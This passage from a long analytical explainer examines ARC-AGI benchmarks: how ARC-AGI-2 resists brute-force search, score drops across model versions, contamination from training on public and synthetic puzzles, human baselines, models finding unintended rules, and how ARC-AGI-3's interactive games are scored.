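They also treat a rule as correct if it reproduces every demonstration pair, but spurious programs such as `always_2` can do that. Their account of o3-preview is also uncertain because it relies on Chollet's speculation that the model searched through a space of programs.

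A harder objection to answer is that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't penalize a solver for the ideas it tests and rejects. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well the solver would do at work where nobody can check an attempt before acting on it.

### How ARC-AGI-2 resists search

Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder to solve by brute force. Its tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas to combine. Reviewers also compared the tasks with one another and removed overlaps where one program would probably have solved two tasks.

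Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have one main transformation, such as "objects fall down". Chollet and colleagues describe four ways in which many of the newer tasks are harder:

- Several rules apply at once. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape.
- Each step depends on the one before. In another task, the solver places objects one at a time, and the position of each depends on where the previous one went.
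- The context changes the rule. One task involves stacking shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outline determines which side.
- Symbols have a meaning that the solver must work out. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. A shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

Each of these makes the program longer and therefore much harder for a brute-force search to find. The symbols also weaken Pfister and Jud's claim that ARC gives the solver a ready-made description of the problem, because the solver has to discover that a rectangle is part of a key before it can look for a rule about colours.

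Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs and got 62% of them right. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. They then divided the evaluation tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. The ARC-AGI-1 sets were not matched this way, which made public and hidden scores hard to compare.

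Wind's program scored 17.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2, or about two tasks out of 120. Nearly every other system failed on ARC-AGI-2 too. The released version of o3 fell from 53% to 3%, and Chollet and colleagues generally regard scores below 5% as noise. The drop in Wind's score therefore doesn't by itself show that the redesign defeated brute force specifically.

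### Did every type of solver fall?

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches up to February 2026, reports that scores fell two- to threefold from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether a system used program synthesis, a neural network or both. The survey attributes the drop to a fundamental weakness in combining familiar ideas in new ways. It estimates that the average rule has 2.7 steps in ARC-AGI-2, up from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1, and treats this increase as the only systematic difference between the versions.

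The table compares some of the older systems with models from October and November 2026. The newer scores come from ARC Prize.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program, 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% | 11-fold |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% | 22-fold |
| Berman's English instructions, 2025 | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4-fold |
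| Reflection's Beam 1.0, October 2026 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 3.1-fold |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 1.2-fold |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, November 2026 | 84.5% | 49.3% | 1.7-fold |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 1.03-fold |

The fall depends much more on the system's strength than the survey's headline suggests. The survey's data included exceptions such as Claude Opus 4.6, which lost only about a quarter of its score, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which went from 96.0% to 84.6%. The strongest models have since almost closed the gap, but the scores of some weaker ones still fall sharply.

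ARC-AGI-2 remains harder, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 5.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 21.9% of ARC-AGI-2, about four times the failure rate. When both scores are high, the ratio between them makes this difference look small.

The survey's explanation was also too narrow, because ARC-AGI-2 has larger grids and more objects as well as longer rules. A system could do worse because it misread the grids or got one cell wrong.

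In early 2026, the leading models cost $7 to $14 per task, while the best Kaggle entry, at $0.20, solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2, according to the survey. One could still argue then that companies were narrowing the gap mainly with money. That argument weakened within a year, as Claude Fable 5.2 passed 90% for under a dollar per task and the best Kaggle entry reached 91.25% on the private tasks.

ARC Prize had predicted that "log-linear scaling", in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of points, would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2. It expected success to require new methods of adapting to a task or entirely new systems. Outsiders can't tell whether the prediction was right, because the companies have disclosed little about their models.

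### Practice on public puzzles

OpenAI trained o3-preview on most of ARC's public training tasks, as the rules allow. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, cite a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 and think that other leading models probably had the same exposure. MindsAI, which had the highest Kaggle score in 2024, also trained on the public evaluation tasks.

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can overfit to ARC without memorizing any hidden task. If the hidden tasks are similar enough to the public ones, little in them will be new to a model trained on a lot of public material. The researchers believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether companies are doing it deliberately.

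Their main evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models each grid as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet Gemini's reasoning included the text "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's software uses these colours for 3 and 6. Since the match between digits and colours is arbitrary, Gemini must have learned it from ARC material and recognized the format.

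Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help a model find a rule, and Gemini could have picked up the colours from public code or research papers. The quotation strongly suggests that Gemini had seen ARC material, but it is only weak evidence that this raised its score. ARC Prize believes that such exposure helps models but says it does not know how much.

### Practice on artificial puzzles

Software can also produce far more practice material than the 1,000 tasks that Chollet wrote by hand. Some programs make new examples of known tasks. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes 400 small programs, one for each public training task of ARC-AGI-1. Each can generate as many new input and output grids as the user wants, all following that task's rule.

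In one of these tasks, the solver draws green borders around three pink rectangles on a cyan 15x15 grid and fills any holes in them with yellow. ARC-GEN moves and resizes the rectangles but by default keeps their number, the colours and the grid size. An older generator, Michael Hodel's RE-ARC, varies those as well, so its examples are more diverse, but a program that solves the original task may fail on them. When Moffitt tried a set of existing solution programs, their success rate was 3.7% on RE-ARC's examples and 100% on ARC-GEN's.

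Generators like these can help a model become very good at 400 known rules, but they can also help catch systems that have only stored the answers. Google used ARC-GEN in a 2025 contest where entrants tried to write the shortest Python program for each task. Organizers worried that entrants would hide the published output grids in their code, so they tested each program on hundreds of new examples.

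Other software generates tasks with new rules, which is a more serious problem for the benchmark. Li and colleagues' 400,000 training tasks and NVARC's 103,000 puzzles include many that no person wrote. Training a system on more rules makes it more likely that a hidden task will combine them in a familiar way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* suggests that gains on the leaderboard may come mostly from this wider coverage of rules rather than "true reasoning".

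Pfister and Jud add that the Kaggle contest limits computing during the test but does not count the computing used for training beforehand. Moghe and Chin avoided this problem in their comparison by using a general-purpose model without further training on ARC, although the model's developer may already have trained it on ARC tasks.

However, after training on this many artificial puzzles, NVARC's small model still solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. This suggests that a system also needs other abilities to benefit from practice, at least with a model of that size. We can infer little from this result about commercial models, which are much larger and whose developers could have generated many more puzzles.

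### Tests with new tasks

Comparing public and hidden scores is one way to look for memorized answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found both scores for only 11 of its 82 approaches. On average, the semi-private score was 10.8 points lower than the public one on ARC-AGI-1, but only 2.0 points lower on ARC-AGI-2. The survey attributes the smaller gap to the few results available. The careful matching of ARC-AGI-2's sets probably also narrowed the gap.

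A small gap between the two scores is some evidence against memorization, but it doesn't resolve Chollet and colleagues' newer concern, because both scores will rise together if a model has practised on puzzles that resemble both sets.

To test whether a high score comes from search or training aimed at ARC, researchers need tasks made separately from it. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks and compared models' results on them with those on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. All three models in the table used a low reasoning setting.

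| Model | Public training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% |

Part of the drop occurs because the new tasks are harder. The training tasks are ARC's easiest, and Beger and colleagues estimate that their new ones are somewhere between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. They based this on their own judgement rather than a study of human test-takers. They kept a task if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, so some may be harder than they thought.

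Claude's 64% is close to its official ARC-AGI-2 score of 68.8%, so there is little reason to suspect that practice on ARC had inflated the official score. Gemini's result is more worrying because Imbue had measured it at 88.1% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which are supposedly harder than the new ones. Practice on ARC could explain the difference, but so could the low reasoning setting. Claude also used about twice as many tokens as the other models on the new tasks, after adjusting for price, so it may have done better partly because it reasoned for longer.

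Beger and colleagues have published their 50 tasks, so future models may train on those too.

### Repeated use of the same hidden tasks

Teams could also tune their systems to the private tasks because the same ones were reused. Suppose a team changes how its program detects objects and its score rises from 31 to 32 tasks. The team doesn't know which task it gained, but it has learned that the change helps on this set. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* lists this among ARC's weaknesses, and Pfister and Jud say that participants could run their systems on the set several hundred times.

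If such tuning had been very effective, the winning systems should have done much worse on hidden tasks they had received no feedback on. The semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 provide a rough check. Wind's program scored 20.6% on the private tasks and 17.0% on the semi-private ones, while the ARChitects' system scored 53.5% and 56.0%. These differences amount to only a few tasks, so they show little sign that repeated feedback gave either system a large advantage.

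Kaggle's live standings for ARC-AGI-2 no longer show scores on the private tasks, so a team can't tune its system to those tasks during the contest, though it can still train on similar puzzles.

### Do ARC scores track ability elsewhere?

If companies had raised their ARC scores only by training their models for it, those models should not have improved much at other tasks. Chollet suggested in 2019 that researchers check whether systems that do well on ARC are also useful elsewhere.

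Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on others, even when they test different subjects.

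These medians don't show how closely ARC scores correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Epoch AI includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but that doesn't show how well each predicts the rest. Epoch AI also warns that correlations look higher when a benchmark covers models released over a long period. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything, so two benchmarks can rank them in the same order without measuring the same ability.

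A correlation between rankings can also hide large differences in ability. Several models that do well on ARC's grid puzzles are poor at its interactive games. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's recent results, the models that scored above 97% on the games also had the highest grid scores, so the rankings agree fairly well. But someone who saw only Inkling's grid scores would have badly overestimated its score on the games.

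This was true even of leading models earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7, had already scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are extremely low, even though they are not the share of games solved, because the games penalize wasted actions.

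ARC scores are weakest as a guide to general usefulness when comparing different types of systems. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with seven million parameters, but it can't answer questions or write code. GPT-4o can do both and would be the better choice for nearly every practical job, yet it solved under 10% of the same benchmark.

The tiny network did learn rules from a few examples, which is the kind of learning Chollet wanted to test. But his definition of intelligence covers a wide range of tasks, and the network learned only grid puzzles. Small networks have also scored far below the top systems. Their results show that a system can get a middling score without general ability, but not that it can score above 90% without it.

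Software built around a model, called a harness, can also weaken the link between the model's score and its general ability. Poetiq's harness added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 without changing the model. Chollet and colleagues noted that each harness they had seen was specific to one domain. The extra points are therefore evidence of how Gemini 3 Pro performs with software designed for ARC puzzles, and very little evidence of how the model would handle other work.

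## Do high-scoring systems find the rules that people find?

A model with a high ARC score may not have found the same rules a person would, even though the puzzles draw on ideas that people share. To check, researchers have measured how well people do on the puzzles and compared people's explanations of their answers with models' explanations.

### How well people do

Chollet's first evidence that people could solve ARC came from three people with high IQs. He reported in 2019 that at least one of them had solved each task. Two people later took the private test and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all 100 tasks. Chollet and colleagues give no details about these two, who were probably not typical.

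*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people recruited through the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most received five random tasks from the 800 public ones, so about ten people tried each task. Participants drew their answers in a grid editor and had three attempts per task, learning after each attempt only whether it was right. They earned $10 regardless of their results and could win a $1 bonus.

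| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

About a quarter of the people who received evaluation tasks left before finishing. The average for three attempts would fall to 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks and rise to 68.9% if they had solved them all. A third of the participants solved every evaluation task they received, while a sixth solved none. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person.

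People's wrong answers were often close. On the evaluation tasks, 73.5% of wrong answers had the right height and width, and those grids had an average of 19% of their cells wrong. About one wrong answer in 11 was a copy of a grid on the screen, usually the test input. People also corrected themselves well, with a second attempt raising their evaluation score by about a quarter, compared with 9% for Greenblatt's GPT-4o system.

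That system's wrong grids also differed from the correct ones by 19% on average, but they differed from people's wrong grids by 25%. People and the system therefore tended to make different mistakes of similar size.

ARC Prize tested people in person for ARC-AGI-2. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus a $5 bonus for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between participants' results and their occupation or experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

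ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, which reflects the rule that two people had to solve at least part of each task, not any one person's score. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* uses a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper to estimate the average person's score at 53% or lower, because an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private task solved it. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test inputs they tried, but that figure seems to include easier training tasks.

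The requirement that two people solve each task also lets in some tasks that most people can't solve. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is still a 26% chance that two or more will succeed. But the average may understate what people can do, because the sessions had a fixed length and participants could earn more by skipping a hard task than by working on it.

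### Which human level have models passed?

"Human level" can refer to the average person, a skilled individual or a whole group, and the three are far apart.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, two attempts | 60% (public evaluation) | about 53% or lower (semi-private) |
| Best known individual | 98% (private) | unknown |
| Group | 100% (private, two people together) | 100% (by design) |
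| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% (semi-private) | 95.8% (semi-private) |

Models first outscored the average person on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, with o3-preview, and on ARC-AGI-2 about a year later. GPT-6.2 is now level with the highest known individual score on ARC-AGI-1, although the model and the person took different hidden tests. No model can beat the group score on ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize kept only tasks that people had solved.

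The forum post suggested that people might do poorly on some ARC-AGI-2 tasks because several answers are equally reasonable, and it predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2's score makes widespread ambiguity less likely, but a model that has practised on many ARC puzzles could have learned which reasonable answers the designers tend to prefer.

### How people put rules into words

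*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) used a two-player game to study the rules people find. The first player saw an ARC task and wrote instructions for solving it. The second saw only the instructions and a new input grid, and had to draw the correct output.

The instructions had three parts: what to expect in the input, the size of the output, and what to do. Writers had to solve the task from their own instructions before anyone else received them. For 354 of 400 tasks, or 88%, at least one set of instructions let another person solve the task, but only about half of all attempts to follow instructions worked.

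For the invented row-filling task, someone might write: "You should see one coloured square on a black grid. Fill its whole row with that colour. You should end up with a single line from side to side." The first sentence describes what to look for, the second is a command, and the third describes the expected result, so the reader can check their work.

Acquaviva and colleagues found that writers used these three kinds of statement roughly equally often. Writers also repeated instructions in different words, apparently because they expected to be misunderstood. About half of the phrases mentioned objects, and three-quarters of those described where objects were relative to each other.

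Like programs, people's instructions contain conditions and loops, such as "keep going until". But they use many more concepts than a typical DSL and rely on the reader to fill in the details. For example, a person can follow the phrase "bump into", but a programmer has to define exactly when two shapes touch and what happens next.

### Testing a concept more than once

A person who understands "top" and "bottom" can use those ideas in many different puzzles. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) tested whether the program that came second in the 2020 Kaggle competition could do the same. The program had solved a task about picking the topmost stripe and another about moving objects to a boundary. On new variations of these ideas, it solved 29% of the top-and-bottom tasks and 8% of the boundary tasks.

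Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, turned this approach into a larger test. They wrote ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test inputs per task. The tasks for a concept differ considerably. In a sameness task, a solver might have to keep only the objects with matching shapes, keep only the lines that point the same way, or check whether two halves of a grid are identical.

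The tasks are meant to be easy for people, so that failures reflect trouble with the concept more than the complexity of the puzzle. With three attempts at each test input, people averaged 91% across the concepts. Wind's winning program from 2020 averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. People scored at least 83% on every concept, while the scores of Wind's program ranged from 23% on copying to 77% on extending lines to a boundary.

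By 2025, reasoning models were nearly as accurate as people on these tasks, but accuracy could not show whether the models were using the intended concepts.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked three reasoning models to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* covers all 480 ConceptARC test inputs, with one attempt at each. The group gave the models the grids as digits or as images, and tested them with and without the ability to run Python. The researchers compared the results with answers and explanations that people gave in the 2023 study, where participants saw the grids as images.

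| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude scored 60.2%, but would have scored 72.5% if the group had accepted correct grids in other formats.

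The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. They called a rule "intended" if it used the concept the task was designed to test, and "unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way. The remaining rules did not fit the demonstrations.

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated that rule. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. Gemini's rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong test output.

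An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In one task about overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of the stack. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. That worked on all the task's test inputs, but it would fail if the bottom shape filled more of its box than the shapes on top did.

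The Python function `own_colour` has a similar weakness, because it works only if the background has the lowest number.

The next table covers only correct answers and leaves out the 19% of people's explanations that the researchers could not classify. The models received the grids as digits and could run Python.

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
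| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 9% for people. The group reports 7% for people because it includes unclassified explanations in the total. With either figure, the models used the intended concepts less often than people did, but still used them for most of their correct answers.

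The models' explanations also referred more often to cells, rows and numbers, while people's referred more often to objects and shapes.

In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the rule a model stated matched its output grid, including when the grid was wrong. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, though a model could still work out a grid one way and describe another. The rules also varied between runs. When each model tried 48 test inputs three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

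The comparison with people is uneven too. People saw colours, so they could not have used the order of the digits. Nobody tested whether people who saw rows of digits would find the same shortcuts. The 2023 study also didn't collect explanations for people's wrong answers, so the table can't show how often people found unintended rules that failed.

Whether unintended rules matter depends on what the score is meant to show. If the goal is only to solve the puzzle, a rule based on the numbers that the file uses for colours is no worse than any other. But Chollet designed ARC to test reasoning with basic ideas such as objects and geometry, and a correct answer that depends on those numbers is poor evidence of such reasoning. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) argues for a stricter standard than ARC's, in which a model of human thinking should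 also match people's biases and errors.

### Replacing the digits

Mitchell's group also tested whether models depend on the usual digits by replacing each one with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. The puzzles stay the same, so a person who saw them in colour would notice no difference. The group gave both versions of the public evaluation tasks to GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort and ran each test twice.

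| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The change lowered GPT-5.2's score by about a sixth on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. The group concluded that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks. That is plausible, but grids of punctuation marks are also unusual outside ARC, so a model that had never seen ARC might score lower on them too. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so its ability did not depend entirely on the familiar format.

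### Is the problem perception?

The models had a different problem with images. All three scored under 6% without Python, but they often identified the intended rule even when they produced the wrong grid. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs and produced a correct grid for 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models misjudged the size of grids, put objects slightly out of place and confused colours. These errors affected 49% to 77% of the answers the researchers could assess, depending on the model.

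Accuracy therefore understated the models' ability to find rules from images and overstated their ability to find them from digits. Python helped o3 with images mainly by letting it read the grids with image-processing software.

Other researchers have also found that models do worse with images. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4V, which can see images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only GPT-4. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found the same drop on ARC puzzles with later models. It argues that images are better for noticing overall patterns and text is better for applying a rule exactly, so a solver should use both.

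*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) concludes that perception limits these models more than reasoning does. The models did substantially better on three sets of visual puzzles when they described the images before reasoning about them.

This explanation fits models that receive images, but official ARC scores come from models that receive digits and can't mistake a 3 for a 4. They may still have trouble recognizing shapes, because the cells of a vertical line are far apart in the text. That could explain why models often describe cells and rows where people describe objects.

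In the 2025 paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu and colleagues tried to avoid both difficulties by treating ARC as a task of turning one image into another. Their network, VARC, gets a fair number of tasks right from visual learning alone. This doesn't show that perception is the main obstacle for language models, which have different strengths and weaknesses.

### Tests on newer models

Mitchell's group classified rules only from 2025 models, which scored far below today's best models on ARC. We therefore can't tell from its results how often a model that scores above 95% relies on unintended rules. Two later studies tested newer models' understanding in other ways.

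Beger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, gave five models from early 2026 the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each task normally, a model had to do five things with its rule:

- Write a Python program for it.
- Decide which of five new input and output pairs followed it.
- Invent a new pair that followed it.
- Repair a pair that broke it.
- Work backwards from an output to a possible input.

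| Model | Normal ARC answer | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Some of the drop comes from combining the tests, since a model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. The order of the models is more informative, because Kimi had the lowest normal score but did about as well as Claude on the five tests together.

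The models were also inconsistent. Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but failed one of the other tests. Its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time, so it usually wasn't applying the rule it had written. However, each test was a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have found a different one. That would be a problem of reliability as much as understanding.

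These five tests have no human scores. Most people can't write Python, and they might make mistakes when checking five pairs of grids in a row. The results show that a correct ARC answer is weak evidence that a model can use the rule in other ways, but they don't show how far models are behind people.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply one rule repeatedly in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new tasks based on the ConceptARC concepts and checked them by hand. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs, whereas a normal ARC task usually has only one test input.

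The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. It did well on tasks about position, such as finding a centre, and badly on counting, ordering and comparing objects.

A model that misses one input in ten may still have the right rule. A solver that knew the rule but made a careless mistake on 10% of grids would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Even so, a single correct answer is weak evidence that this model can apply a rule consistently. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with published weights, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

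They also looked for signs of shared concepts inside Qwen3.5-27B by recording its internal activity after it had processed each task's demonstrations, then checking which tasks produced similar activity. In the later layers, tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity even when their grids looked different. A task's activity was closer to that of another task with the same operation than to that of a task with a different operation 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Grouping by concepts such as "inside and outside" was weaker, at 64.5%.

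This suggests that the model represents something more general than the details of each puzzle, though its groupings only partly match the concepts people used to design the tasks. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses these groupings to produce its answers.

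## What does the interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, add to the test?

ARC-AGI-3 lets the solver experiment. In a grid puzzle, the solver sees all the evidence at the start and can only guess if the demonstrations fit two different rules. The interactive format addresses one of Chollet's own complaints about the original puzzles. Chollet and colleagues call it the first major change of format since the series began.

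### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, each played on a 64x64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do, and gets no instructions or stated goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers.

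*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical report, lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, deciding what to aim for, and planning a way to get there. The grid puzzles mainly tested model-building.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Pressing keys at random sometimes wins a first level, with a chance of 1 in 355 in the game ls20. ARC Prize generally limited the chance of a random win to 1 in 10,000 but made allowances for tutorials.

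The designers also used program length to check that their games were different enough. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of separate programs for each, the games probably had too much in common.

Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the 110 hidden games, which deliberately use different mechanics. ARC Prize made the two sets differ because it believes that practice on public grid puzzles had prepared models too well for the hidden puzzles.

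### Experiments that cost points

Suppose a game used the same rule as the invented row-filling task. The player clicks on a cell of colour 2, and its row fills with 2s. The rule could be "fill the row with the cell's colour" or "fill the row with colour 2". The task's three demonstrations fit both rules, but in the game the player can find out which is right with one click on a cell of colour 5.

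In ARC-AGI-3, each action can give the system new evidence but also counts against its score, much as Chollet proposed in 2019. The score therefore reflects some of the system's experience, but not what it learned before the test.

The games also partly address Pfister and Jud's objection that a solver isn't penalized for wrong ideas on a grid puzzle. Testing a wrong idea in a game uses up actions and may lose the solver a life. However, only actions in the game count, so a model can still reason for any length of time, or run a huge search in its own simulation of the game, without losing points.

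### How the score works

For each level that an AI system completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

```
level score = (human actions / AI actions)^2
```

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that beats the baseline can score at most 115% on a level, according to both ARC Prize's documentation and the text of the technical report. The report's formula would allow 132%, because it applies the limit before squaring.

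The score for a game is an average over its levels, weighted by level number. Here is an invented example with five levels, the number the report uses in its own examples:

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight x score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0 |
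| **Total: 15** | | | | **4.42** |

The game score is 4.42 / 15, or 29%, even though the system completed four of the five levels and never took more than twice as many actions as the baseline. If it had matched the baseline on all four, it would have scored 10 / 15, or 67%, which is the most it could score without finishing the last level, however few actions it took. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

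To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline on a level. A level finished at that limit earns 4%, so a system that finished every level would score at least 4% overall. A score below 1% therefore means the system left most levels unfinished.

Squaring the ratio discourages brute force. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, while the runner-up built a map of the states it had reached. Both tried as many actions as they could in search of a winning combination.

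### How well do people play?

The human baseline comes from tests of the general public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes paid sessions similar to those for ARC-AGI-2. Participants had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the models. This account reports 458 participants, while ARC Prize's technical report gives 486. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

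ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure describes the group, not a typical person. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In the published results for all the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions, and the hidden games are harder.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Because it excludes people who got stuck, it is more demanding than an average over everyone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

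ARC Prize first set the baseline at the second-best player's number of actions. It switched to the median after noticing that a lucky early choice could let someone finish a level in fewer actions than skilled players could. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who used fewer actions than the baseline on most levels could make up for one bad level. A system can therefore score 100% on a game even if it uses more actions than the baseline on some levels.

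### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows how scores rose during 2026. The standard harness is the same for every model, while a provider adapter uses features of one company's service.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | about 30% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
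| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The March figure is from the technical report, which uses the revised scoring. The Decoder gave 0.25% for the same model at launch, when no model that ARC Prize tested reached 1%. The November figures are from Faisal. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would still put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness.

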